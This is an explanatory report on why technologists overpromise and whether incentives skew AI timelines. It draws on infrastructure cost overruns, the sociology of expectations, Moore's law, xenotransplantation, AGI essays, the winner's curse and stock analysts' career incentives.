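# Why technologists overpromise, and whether AI forecasts are distorted by the same incentives

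## What counts as overpromising

Overpromising is claiming that a technology will arrive sooner, or have a larger effect, than the evidence available at the time supports. Start-up founders, research laboratories and governments all do it. Sociologists have studied how such promises affect the people who hear them, while psychologists and economists have focused more on whether the people who make them fool themselves and what they stand to gain. The subject matters for artificial intelligence because companies raise very large sums on forecasts of what AI will soon do, and many warnings about AI rest on similar forecasts.

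Showing that somebody has overpromised is harder than it looks, because knowing whether they met the date they gave is not enough to tell.

### Forecast, promise and expectation

When the founder of a small company says "our product ships in two years", she is making a forecast, a claim about the future that will turn out true or false. She is also making a promise, because she has given her listeners a right to complain if nothing ships. Her statement becomes an expectation, meaning a public statement about what a technology will do that others act on, once an investor sends money or an engineer leaves another job because of it.

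A speaker's words alone do not settle whether they are predicting or promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses J. L. Austin's term "illocutionary force" for which kind of act an utterance is, and gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. This ambiguity helps founders, who can let investors hear a promise and, when the date slips, say it was only a forecast.

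An expectation also needs an audience. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) says that influential visions are always shared between several parties, so a hunch that a founder keeps private does not count. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes technological promise as "a tacit contractual language" and urges scholars to look at the future rather than into it. This means studying how people use a statement about the future to gather resources today, without asking whether it will come true. That approach explains a good deal about why people make promises, but it does not address their accuracy, which is half of this report's question.

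The two halves also interact, because promising a technology helps to create the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of corporate visions of AI, takes this finding from the sociological literature. Whether the founder's two-year timeline is realistic may therefore depend on how many people believe it.

"Hype" is a looser word than "overpromising". *Technology hypes* (Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, 2023) describes it as suggesting a rise and then a fall in attention and confidence, with a hint that people are reacting inappropriately. Overpromising concerns only the statement and the evidence behind it, so a claim that the public ignores can still be an overpromise.

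### Signed error

Suppose the founder speaks in January 2020, which puts the forecast date at January 2022, and the product actually ships in January 2025. The signed error is the actual date minus the forecast date:

signed error = 2025 − 2022 = +3 years

A positive number means the forecast was too early. If the product had shipped in January 2021, the signed error would have been −1 year.

The sign of the error matters when averaging over many forecasts. Suppose one forecaster is always three years too early, and another is three years too early half the time and three years too late the other half. Both miss by three years every time. But if early forecasts count as positive errors, the second forecaster's average error is zero, while the first's is +3 years, which reflects a consistent lean toward early dates.

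Whether someone overpromised depends on what they had reason to believe, so it can't always be judged from signed error, which compares the forecast with what happened. If the engineers had estimated four years and the founder said two, the founder overpromised, even if a supplier's unexpected breakthrough then let the product ship on time. But if two years was a fair reading of the evidence and a fire destroyed the factory, the founder did not overpromise, even though the forecast was off by three years.

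American securities law draws a similar line. The Ninth Circuit's *18.4 Securities—Forward-Looking Statements*, guidance from the federal appeals court for the western states, quotes a ruling that the failure of a forecast "does not retroactively make it a misrepresentation". The law protects many statements about the future if they come with meaningful cautionary language, or if the speaker did not actually know they were false. This standard is lenient enough that a founder could meet it while naming a date that the evidence did not support.

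### Four ways to be three years early

The same three-year error can have different causes. The table gives four versions of the founder's story, each with an observation that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Cause | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate inflation | The engineers' plan allowed five years; the founder said two to win the investment | Internal plans or private messages with a later date than the public one |
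| Optimism bias | Everyone at the company sincerely believed in two years | Private and public dates that agree, and a habit of running late even on tasks where a short estimate earns nothing |
| Selection effect | Nine companies made honest estimates of between two and eight years; the investor funded the one that said two | The estimates of all nine companies, which average the correct five years |
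| Bad luck | Two years was a fair estimate; a factory fire cost three more | A record of the fire and, over many forecasts, errors on both sides of zero |

Most careful work on telling these apart concerns railways, roads and public buildings, where both forecasts and outcomes are recorded. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sorts forecasting errors into honest delusion, deception and bad luck, and notes that managers usually blame bad luck.

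Some overoptimistic predictions are sincere. The psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students for realistic predictions of when they would finish their honours theses. The students had little to gain from naming a short time, yet they took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% of them overran. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when you know that most similar tasks ran late.

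Flyvbjerg and colleagues look for deception by comparing forecasters with different incentives. Promoters of rail projects typically compete for discretionary government grants, while road funding tends to arrive in blocks, so road planners have less reason to make any one road look good on paper. Cost overruns on rail are on average twice those on roads. Rail planners overestimate passenger numbers by around 100%, while road planners show no such bias in their traffic forecasts.

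Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, point out that selection can produce one-sided errors without any dishonesty. An authority that funds whichever projects look cheapest tends to pick those whose planners accidentally underestimated the costs. The projects it builds then run over budget on average, even if the estimates for all the candidates, built and unbuilt, were right on average. The effect grows as competition for funding gets tougher. The contrast between rail and road therefore fits selection nearly as well as it fits deception. Road planners also get more practice because roads are more common, which may explain some of the difference.

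More direct evidence suggests that some forecasts are deliberately skewed. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Planners have also admitted in interviews that they often know a budget is too low and find it hard to tell the politicians. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deception, but they object to inferring it from lopsided errors alone.

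Real cases often mix the causes. The Sydney Opera House had an initial budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400%. According to Kim Utzon, the architect's son, politicians published a figure one-eighth of the real budget to get the building approved. He put the true overrun at about 100% and said "the rest was politics". He was defending his father, so he is not a neutral source, but a full diagnosis would divide the error as he did, between deliberate misstatement and everything else.

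Finding such a split usually requires observing what people say in private. Bareis and colleagues recommend following people from their public performances to "backstage" settings such as team meetings and the laboratory. They note that scientists readily reject certain visions among colleagues but still use them to win funding.

Evidence of what people say in private can miss incentive bias, though. Incentive bias is a shift in what someone forecasts, caused by what they gain or lose from the forecast, and it need not involve lying. A founder whose company depends on a forecast of two years may come to believe it, and the founder's private messages would then match the public statements. Detecting this kind of bias would require comparing people who have the same information but different stakes.

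Few people know a technology well without having a stake in it, because those who build it tend both to profit from it and to know the most about it. Better information may therefore explain many of the forecasts that a technology will arrive early. If a founder has seen a working prototype and an outside analyst has not, the founder's forecast of two years may be better than the analyst's forecast of six. Disagreement between insiders and outsiders is therefore weak evidence of bias until the outcome is known or the insiders publish what they have seen. But knowing more does not guarantee a better public forecast, as the rail planners' admissions show.

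### Capability, product and wide use

It is often unclear what event a forecast is about, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. "Robots will fold our laundry by 2022" might mean that a laboratory will have shown a robot folding clothes as well as a person does (a demonstrated capability), or that a company will be selling such a robot. It might also mean that the robots will be common enough to change how households spend their time and what laundries charge (wide use with economic effects). Suppose the demonstration comes in 2022, the product in 2025 and wide use in 2035. The signed error is then zero, +3 years or +13 years, depending on what the speaker meant.

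A forecast can be right about what a technology can do and wrong about how widely it will be used, since a machine that works in a laboratory may still be too expensive or too unreliable for most buyers, or they may not want it. In a study of 44 urban rail projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, the trains ran, but passenger numbers were on average half of what planners had forecast. In medicine, Brown and Michael observed in 2003 that what the word "breakthrough" promises has all too often failed to materialise, and that many heavily promoted fields of biotechnology had yet to bring a product into clinical use.

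Vague targets also make it easy to claim afterwards that a forecast was right. Brown and Michael describe a common tendency to redefine earlier expectations to fit what happened. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down the event, and the test for whether it has happened, when they make the forecast.

In AI, the most clearly defined targets are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is evidence of a capability, but it does not show that anyone has a product to sell, let alone that the economy has changed. Many of the forecasts that attract the most attention have much vaguer targets. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Some definitions of AGI are much more demanding than others,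 so two people who both forecast AGI by 2030 may have different events in mind.

### Forecasts whose date has not come

A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can be scored in 2026 only if the event has already happened. In that case, the predicted date was too late, and the forecast's signed error is negative. Otherwise, the date may still prove too early, too late or exactly right.

Scoring only the forecasts whose dates have passed is misleading, because it leaves out the more cautious forecasters, who named later dates. Suppose five people forecast when a certain robot will go on sale, and name 2022, 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2038. If the robot goes on sale in 2030, the first two forecasts are 8 and 5 years too early, the third is right, and the last two are 5 and 8 years too late. The errors average zero, so the group is not biased in either direction. But someone who checks in 2026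 finds only two expired forecasts, both too early, and may conclude that people always promise this robot too soon.

Counting only technologies that have arrived biases the result in the other direction. It leaves out those that were promised for 2022, say, and still do not exist, which include the worst overpromises. A fairer method is to take all the forecasts a group made at one time, including the unfulfilled ones, and record what is already known about each. For example, if a technology forecast for 2022 still does not exist in 2026, the forecast was at least four years too early.

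This is a serious limitation for AGI. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) coins the term "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change set so far in an undefined future that nobody can readily verify them now, though they continue to attract attention and investment. The description fits some statements about AGI well, but that isn't evidence that they are inflated, because an honest and accurate forecast about 2045 would be just as impossible to check today. We can check the shorter-range forecasts that the same people have made, but this assumes that someone's accuracy about next year's benchmark scores is some guide to their accuracy on AGI, which may not hold.

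The people whose forecasts matter most have different things at stake. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need investors and staff, and predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon may help attract both. Safety advocates, the people and organisations that argue publicly that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, also have a reason to predict an early date, since it may make their warnings more urgent. Superforecasters, people with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually have less at stake, but they may also know less about what is happening inside the companies. Do these incentives distort AI forecasts, and if so, do they make the dates too early or too late?

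## How promises about technology recruit money, people and policy

Incentives can distort a forecast only if the forecaster gains something by making it, such as money, staff or a helpful change in the law. Since the early 1990s, a group of mostly European sociologists has studied how statements about the future attract these things. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, an early doctoral thesis on the subject, argued that people turn promises into requirements, so that once enough of them accept that something can be done, somebody has to do it. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, later introduced the approach to readers of a technology management journal.

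### From promise to requirement

Van Lente followed promises at three scales: one research project at the Dutch chemicals company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Membranes are thin sheets that let some substances through and block others. They can remove salt from seawater or clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. In van Lente's account, a social world grew up around the promise of what membranes might do. In 1998, he and Arie Rip argued that "membrane technology" was at first mostly rhetoric, and that laboratories and firms then did the work that gave it substance.

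A simplified version of the story, with invented characters, shows how this can happen. A chemist tells a ministry that membranes will replace distillation, the energy-intensive method of separating liquids by boiling them. Others now have to decide how to respond, because a rival may act on the claim even if they do nothing. A company that builds distillation equipment can dismiss her or hire a membrane specialist in case she is right. A university group that works on dialysis filters realizes it can call itself a membrane technology group.

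When people respond to a promise about technology, they turn a vague hope into a research agenda. If membranes are going to replace distillation, for example, somebody has to find materials that survive heat and don't clog. A ministry can set aside funds for specific problems like these. Research groups then repeat the wording of the promise in their grant applications, and students start careers in the field.

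By this point the promise has become an obligation. The official who created the fund has to show results, the researchers have agreed to milestones, and the company has told its shareholders about its new membrane division. Anyone who doubts that membranes will ever replace distillation can still say so, but will have to explain what the money was for. When the researchers report early results, they make new promises, and the promise–requirement cycle starts again.

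Nobody has to lie, or even be confident, for this cycle to continue. The company hired its specialist because its rivals might believe the chemist, whether or not its own managers did. The cycle is hard to stop by persuading individuals because each is responding to what the others will probably do.

Such promises are sometimes useful. *Biomass boom or bubble?*, a study of attempts to make gas from plant matter, says that expectations drive a technology's early development because its performance is still poor. A funder who judged every prototype against finished products would never fund anything new. According to van Lente, expectations at AKZO protected the research project as well as shaping its agenda.

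But protecting one option can hold back another. Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* describes how promoters attach their technology to an urgent problem and dismiss other ways of solving it. In the 1980s, supporters of genetically modified crops offered them as the answer to world hunger, and molecular biologists were eager to present conventional plant breeding as an old technique with no potential left. Research on farming methods that relied less on new seeds then struggled to compete. An option that nobody develops early falls further behind, so the promoters' claim that there is no alternative can become truer over time.

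Promises recruit governments in much the same way. Joly quotes a US commerce official who told a conference in 2004 that halting progress in nanotechnology would be unethical, because the technology might feed the hungry and let the blind see. Promises like these make developing a technology seem like a duty, so people who want to slow it down have to justify themselves.

Promises about a technology can also determine who sits on the committee overseeing it. In the 1990s many surgeons expected to transplant whole pig organs into people (xenotransplantation). A British regulator told Brown and Michael that the body overseeing the field had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because its founders were thinking about whole organs, not cells for treating brain disease. Brown (2003) adds in *Hope Against Hype* that hopes of enormous benefits helped justify primate experiments that were among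 the most severe British law allowed.

### Moore's law

The best-known expectation that helped make itself true is about computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he projected that this would continue. Ten years later, by then at Intel, he reported that it had. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he also slowed the projection to a doubling every two years, which reduces the growth projected over a decade from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

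The industry came to treat the projection as a target. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different companies supply the tools and materials for them. A firm that builds machines for printing circuits gains little from finishing a new machine two years before the chemicals it needs are ready. If everyone expects the same density of components in four years, each supplier knows what to aim for and when. Each chip maker also knows roughly what its rivals will be selling by then, and so what it stands to lose by falling behind.

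*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, describes the law as a tool that Gordon Moore designed to push his engineers, sell chips and outcompete other firms. Intel could keep to the law's schedule only if other companies developed the right materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law across the industry. They also set up national and international roadmaps for chip technology. Moore later described the law as "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry" (quoted in Van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

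IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* contrasts two views of how much progress would have happened without the prediction. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks the law is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. Brock compares it to a law passed by Congress, and says leading firms agreed to maintain it because it helped them coordinate. Both could be partly right, if physics allowed the progress and the shared target set its pace. Nobody can measure the contribution of each, because there was no separate chip industry that developed without Moore's law to compare against.

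Moore's law also looks more accurate than it should because people have changed both its rate and the quantity it predicts, which makes it easier to fulfil. Mollick (2006), who traces how the law became a self-fulfilling prophecy, gives the popular version as computer speed doubling every year or two, but Moore's original projection was about the number of components on a chip.

### What "performative" means

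Sociologists call a statement performative when making it helps change the thing it describes. The standard example, which Joly takes from the sociologist Robert Merton, is a rumour that a bank is about to collapse. Depositors who hear it withdraw their money, which can ruin even a sound bank because banks depend on their depositors' confidence.

Technologies depend on confidence too, though less completely. As more people use a technology, manufacturers learn to make it more cheaply, users find out what it is good for, and other firms build products that work with it. Belief that the technology will succeed can start this process.

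The money a promise attracts can also hide how inflated the forecast was. Suppose a device would arrive in 2035 with its current funding, but its promoter promises it for 2030. The promise attracts money, and the device arrives in 2032. The signed error is only +2 years, but unless there was already good reason to expect the extra money, the promised date was five years earlier than the evidence supported.

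Belief cannot make an impossible device work, and it may do little for a possible one if nobody knows how to solve the remaining problem, even with money. In the 1990s xenotransplantation had drug-company money, a patients' lobby and prominent scientists behind it. A leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology recalled the mood to Brown and Michael as "clinical trials next week that sort of stuff". Researchers were concentrating on hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on a foreign organ, and many thought the rest would be easy once they had overcome it, but there were further immune barriers.

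The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British company Imutran almost overnight, as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. Brown explains the sudden withdrawal with van Lente's argument that as doubts about a technology grow, its advocates have to promise more to keep their supporters, until the effort becomes too great and support collapses all at once. An outside observer could therefore see the boldest promises shortly before a field fails.

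Surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient in 2024, after gene editing had improved greatly. Such transplants were possible, but the tools they needed weren't available in the 1990s, despite the enthusiasm for them.

### Who believes the promise

People who work on a technology can be less certain about it than the people who use it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, described a "certainty trough", in which uncertainty is high among those closest to the work and those furthest from it, and lowest among those in between. The people who produce the knowledge know how messy the experiments were. People who are hostile to the technology, or committed to a rival, doubt it for their own reasons. The users in between trust the results without having seen how researchers got them.

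Brown and Michael find a similar pattern in their interviews about xenotransplantation. Scientists who raise money seem to contradict it, because they make confident claims in public. Brown and Michael argue that these scientists are cautious as researchers, but that as entrepreneurs they become users of their own results and move into the trough.

The trough fits the planners and laboratory scientists who admit private doubts about their public forecasts, but the interviews give it only modest support. Brown and Michael call them a small snapshot, and they took place after the field had disappointed people, when it was easy to remember having had doubts. Even so, the kidney surgeon admitted that he and many of his colleagues "did not realise it was going to be a long haul", so being close to the work had not made them cautious enough. The trough also describes how confident people are, not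 how accurate they are, so it doesn't show that the doubters at either end are right.

Buyers far from the laboratory often pay somebody else to judge promises about technology. In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams study these "promissory organizations", firms whose business is producing expectations about technology, and ask why some of their promises influence buyers and innovators more than others do. The consultancy Gartner is the most familiar example. Its "hype cycle" is a curve on which excitement about a new technology rises to a peak, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers more slowly as the technology proves itself. Gartner places current technologies along the curve to help companies decide when to invest.

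A founder loses credibility if her product never appears, but a firm that sells advice on many technologies can survive being wrong about any one of them. Joly objects instead that the curve makes disappointment look like a natural stage that every technology passes through, so nobody has to answer for the promises that caused it. It also implies a recovery, which many technologies never have.

### Why disappointment rarely ends the practice

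Failed promises can reduce support for a technology. In *Competing expectations*, Bakker (2011) blamed the hydrogen car's low standing at the time largely on its supporters' past overpromising. He also found that when general expectations are low, people choosing which technologies to back narrow their choices, partly because a long list of options suggests that none is convincing. AI research has lost funding in similar circumstances. Usually, though, one field suffers while people go on making the same kind of promise about another.

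Brown and Michael asked people involved in xenotransplantation (transplants from animals to people) what they had once expected of it, and nearly all of them recalled early promise followed by disappointment. They disagreed about whether stem cells, which were then attracting similar hopes, would follow the same pattern. A kidney surgeon thought they would not, because putting a pig kidney into a person went "against basic biology" and using stem cells did not. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, known for its work on cloning, expected stem cells to run into the same obstacles and said that "the pressure is to hype".

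They had drawn different lessons from the same failure. A failure caused by something specific to pigs gives no reason to doubt the next technology, but one caused partly by researchers' need to exaggerate to get funding does. Brown and Michael suggest that people close to the primary research were more likely to extend their doubts to other technologies. A few interviews are weak evidence for this, and the surgeon's argument had some merit, since technologies do face different obstacles.

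While a field is still active, people can also see bad results as consistent with its promise. Kornelia Konrad argues that they interpret a project's results using the same expectations that the results should test. If a transplanted organ survives for a month and then fails, people can take this as evidence against the idea, or as proof that the only remaining problem is making the organ last longer.

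The costs often fall on people other than those who made the promise. An entrepreneur can profit from a rising share price years before anyone knows whether the treatment works, then move to a newer field when expectations drop. In Iceland, supporters of the genetics company deCODE told the public that it would bring them new drugs and a share of the profits. The government pressed for people to be able to buy shares before the company was listed, and many people bought them. By the time Brown wrote in 2003, the shares had fallen to less than a tenth of their original value.

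### Promises about AGI

Some visions are much broader than a promise about kidneys or chips. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, call them "sociotechnical imaginaries". They define these as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. An imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live and, usually, of who should be in charge of making that happen.

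Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* applies the idea to two frontier developers by comparing essays their chief executives published in the autumn of 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is much longer and more hedged. Barkett finds four moves in both essays. Each author denies being a prophet but still prophesies, presents AGI as the next stage of history, concedes real risks within an optimistic story, and implies that his company is essential to a good outcome without presenting it as a business.

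Rival companies have reasons to sound different, so Barkett takes the similarity as a sign that the moves come partly from the companies' shared position and not just from the two men's personalities. He grants that imitation or common market pressures may explain some of it. The sample is only two essays, with no comparison group. An academic with no company to promote might also call AGI inevitable and hedge about the risks, which would suggest that the moves come from the subject rather than the companies' position.

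A more cynical reader could say that talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation, while humanitarian talk helps with regulators. Barkett thinks this is true but incomplete, because such essays also help create a role for their authors as trusted stewards of humanity's future. The cynical reading is still more useful for studying incentive bias because it is easier to test. For example, one could check whether a company's timelines get shorter when it is raising money.

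Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" to describe promises too distant to verify, and examines how they survive. He lists several uncertainties about AGI, including what it is, what it will be for, when it will come and what it will do to society. These leave room for what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. Venture capitalists looking for companies that might grow enormously invest in these fictions, which makes the promises look more credible.

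Belsunces Gonçalves also draws on earlier research to argue that vague promises recover from disappointment more easily than narrow ones. A new kind of insulin fails if it doesn't control blood sugar, but the supporters of a technology with no fixed use can move on to another use. This could plausibly explain why enthusiasm for AGI would outlast failures. It doesn't show that the enthusiasm is mistaken, because a technology that really was useful for almost everything would have an equally broad promise. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the promises of AGI as inflated from the start, so his paper explains how inflated promises would spread but does not establish that the promises of AGI are inflated.

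Grand promises can attract opponents as well as supporters. Brown observes that exaggerated hopes for biotechnology fed exaggerated fears. Critics who take a promise at face value to attack it may end up spreading it, a pattern Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype".

### What the approach leaves out

Sociologists of expectations mostly choose not to judge whether promises are true. Barkett sets aside the accuracy of the companies' projections to ask how outsiders could contest their authority. Brown goes further and argues that nobody can separate hype from a technology's real value, even in principle. He reasons that a technology's current value depends on what people expect of it, so there is no independent "fundamental" value to compare the expectations with.

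That argument is reasonable for share prices, which depend on expectations, but much weaker for the claims on which those prices are based. Investors' hopes do not change whether a pig kidney keeps a baboon alive for six months. Brown himself writes that early hopes are seldom "proportionate to actual future results", which he could know only by comparing the two.

The scholars' best reply is that comparing promises with outcomes usually comes too late to help. A ministry deciding whether to fund membranes can't yet know how they will turn out, but it can ask who is making the promise, what they need from their listeners and what they say in private. Brown wants the public to hear more of the uncertainty that laboratories express in private, which would help people judge a forecast before its date arrives. This is a good reason to study how promises work, but researchers can still measure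 a forecast's accuracy by calculating its signed error once the date has passed.

The approach may also be able to explain any outcome. Sociologists can say that a promise helped to create a technology if it arrives, and that the promise was hype if it doesn't, so Moore's law and xenotransplantation fit equally well. Predicting whether a new technology will arrive requires knowing what obstacles it faces and whether money and coordination can remove them, which is a question for engineers and biologists as much as for sociologists.

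Finally, researchers have often chosen technologies because they were famous for hype, so their cases naturally include many disappointments. Brown and Michael found similarly circular reasoning in their interviews, where people took high hopes as a sign that a technology was young and then explained the hopes by its youth. Some studies have tried to address this selection problem. *Biomass boom or bubble?* follows a technology before and after the hype, and *Comparing technological hype cycles*, by van Lente, Spitters and Peine, looks for differences between hypes. But studies like these still include only technologies that were hyped.

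## Why competition rewards inflated forecasts

A funder who picks the most promising project can end up with an inflated forecast even if every applicant is honest, as Eliasson and Fosgerau argued about public works. A small model shows how large the effect can be.

### Ten honest teams

Suppose ten equally good teams apply for a grant to build the same device. Each would need ten years, but none of them knows this. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of such estimates fall between eight and twelve years. The funder gives the grant to the team with the shortest estimate.

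The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the middle. The winner's forecast is therefore too early by an average of

1.54 × 2 = 3.1 years

The winner typically promises the device in about seven years and delivers it in ten, although the ten teams' errors average zero. The winning forecast gets worse as more teams apply. On average, it is 1.7 years too early with three applicants and 5 years too early with a hundred.

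In auctions, economists call this the winner's curse. Oil companies that bid for drilling rights have to estimate how much oil is there, and the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated the most. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a more general version, in which anyone who picks the best of several options using uncertain estimates should expect it to be worth less than estimated. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value are unbiased with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

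They recommend adjusting the estimates using Bayesian methods, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". In the grant example, the funder would move each estimate towards the average, by an amount that depends on how much the teams really differ. If the teams are all equally good, the differences between their estimates are noise and the funder should ignore them. If the teams' true times also vary, with a standard deviation of two years around the average of ten, then half of the variation in the estimates is real, and the funder should expect a team that says six years to take about eight.

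In this second case, the winner's forecast is only 2.2 years too early on average, and the winner is about 2.2 years faster than a typical team. The funder was right to choose the team with the earliest date, but should have expected it to finish later than that date. Smith and Winkler found the same pattern in figures they corrected in 2007, where expected disappointment shrank as the options' true values moved further apart.

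So far every team has been honest, but a team can improve its chance of winning by shortening its estimate. If one team takes off two years while the other nine stay honest, its chance rises from 10% to about 34%. If the other nine then do the same, every team is back to a 10% chance, and the winner's forecast is now 5.1 years too early on average.

### Choosing how much to exaggerate

Teams don't take ten years off their estimates, partly because they expect to pay for it later. A simple model weighs the gain against the penalty. Let *b* be the number of years by which a speaker's public date is earlier than the date the speaker really expects. Each year of earliness brings a gain of *g*, perhaps in funding or attention. The speaker also expects a penalty, which depends on the chance *p* that somebody will check the forecast and hold the speaker to it, and on how severe the consequences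 would be, *k*. The speaker's expected payoff is

g·b − p·k·b²/2

The penalty contains *b* squared because people usually forgive a small miss but not a large one. Each extra year of exaggeration adds the same gain, *g*, while the extra penalty, p·k·b, keeps growing. The speaker does best by stopping where the two are equal:

b* = g/(p·k)

| Situation | g | k | p | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
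| An early date pays, and people rarely check | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 years early |
| An early date pays, and people always check | 2 | 4 | 1 | Half a year early |
| A late date pays, and people rarely check | −1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 year late |

The numbers in this illustration are invented and do not estimate anyone's actual bias. The illustration shows that checking reduces exaggeration without removing it, and that incentives can push a forecast in either direction. A builder who earns a bonus for finishing ahead of schedule has a negative *g*, and an AI company that wants to avoid regulation may have one too.

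Exaggeration can continue even when listeners know how much speakers exaggerate and correct for it. If every team understates its timeline by two years, an experienced funder adds two years back. But the funder will then take an honest team's "ten years" to mean twelve, so that team has to exaggerate to be understood correctly.

Some stock analysts seem to benefit from a predictable bias. According to *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, analysts deliberately forecast low to make their errors more consistent, even though this somewhat reduces their stated accuracy, and consistent analysts are less likely to be demoted. This makes sense if clients value errors they can correct for.

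### How far to discount an interested speaker

Listeners usually know that a speaker has a motive, but not how much it biases her. Suppose a listener thinks a technology has a 25% chance of arriving soon, and a founder who is raising money then says that it will. Founders in her position would say "soon" 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false.

Suppose that 100 of 400 technologies will arrive soon. Founders would predict that 95 of those 100 will arrive soon, but they would say the same about 240 of the other 300. Only 95 of their 335 predictions would be correct, or about 28%, so a founder's prediction would barely raise a listener's estimate above the 25% base rate.

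Now suppose the speaker is a neutral expert who says "soon" for 80% of the technologies that will arrive soon and 20% of those that won't. That is 80 of the 100 that will and 60 of the 300 that won't, so 80 of the expert's 140 announcements are correct. A listener who hears "soon" should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the technology will arrive soon from 25% to 57%.

The founder's motive weakens her testimony but does not show that her claim is false. The listener's estimate still ends up slightly above 25%. Someone who learns of the motive and concludes that the technology isn't coming has overcorrected.

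The founder's forecast would be much more informative if she said "not soon" rather than "soon". She would say "not soon" about 5 of the 100 technologies that will arrive soon and 60 of the 300 that won't, so the listener's estimate should fall to about 8%. The neutral expert's "not soon" would have the same effect. The founder can also make "soon" more convincing by offering evidence that would be hard to produce if the forecast were false, such as a prototype that outsiders can test.

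### Optimism and analysts' careers

Stock analysts are a useful test of these ideas because they forecast company earnings in exact numbers that people can check within months. The brokerage houses that employ them collect commissions when investors trade and fees when companies issue new shares, so optimism is often good for business.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, used the forecasts of 12,336 stock analysts between 1983 and 2000 to study whose careers went well. They counted moving to one of the ten most prestigious brokerage houses as a promotion and moving away from one as a demotion. They measured accuracy by comparing analysts who covered the same companies, and optimism by how often an analyst's forecast was above the average of the others' forecasts.

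Among analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely than other analysts to move up, a chance of roughly 5% a year instead of about 2.7%. They were also 38% less likely to move down. The most accurate tenth were 41% more likely to move up, and the least accurate tenth were 62% more likely to move down.

The penalty for inaccuracy fell during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Up to 1995, being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's yearly chance of moving down by about 8 percentage points. From 1996 to 2000, the increase was less than 5 points. The evidence that the reward for optimism grew was weaker.

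These results suggest that *g* was positive for analysts, but they do not show that any analyst changed a forecast to get promoted. The optimists may have had other strengths. Hong and Kubik point out that it takes some skill to write an optimistic report that investors will believe.

Employers can also get optimistic forecasts by hiring optimists, which is a selection effect. Hong and Kubik cite an example from the financial press. Jonathan Cohen, who valued technology stocks with financial models and could not accept company managers' projections, left Merrill Lynch. The firm then hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow the managers' projections.

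### Forecasts that start high and end low

If incentives drive the bias, it should change direction when the incentives do. Earnings forecasts are a way to check this, because the incentives change during the year. Early in the year, high forecasts help sell a company's shares. Just before the company announces its results, its managers prefer forecasts that are slightly too low, because investors tend to reward companies that beat them.

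Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found that between 1984 and 2001 analysts typically started with forecasts that were too high and lowered them as the earnings announcement approached. By the mid-to-late 1990s, their last forecasts were too low on average.

The researchers then looked at whether managers and other insiders sold shares after the announcement, since sellers gain most from a pleasant surprise. The chance that the last forecasts were too low was 66% for an average company whose insiders sold more shares than they bought, and 54% for one whose insiders did not. The chance of a full switch from too high to too low was 27% with net selling and 21% without.

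Richardson and colleagues could not observe what managers said to analysts. Insiders may also sell more when good results have pushed up the share price, which would create part of the difference. Still, optimism bias alone would not explain why the same analysts became too pessimistic about the same companies within months. Managers may sometimes want their company to miss forecasts, and Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) studied their incentives to guide forecasts upwards to make that happen.

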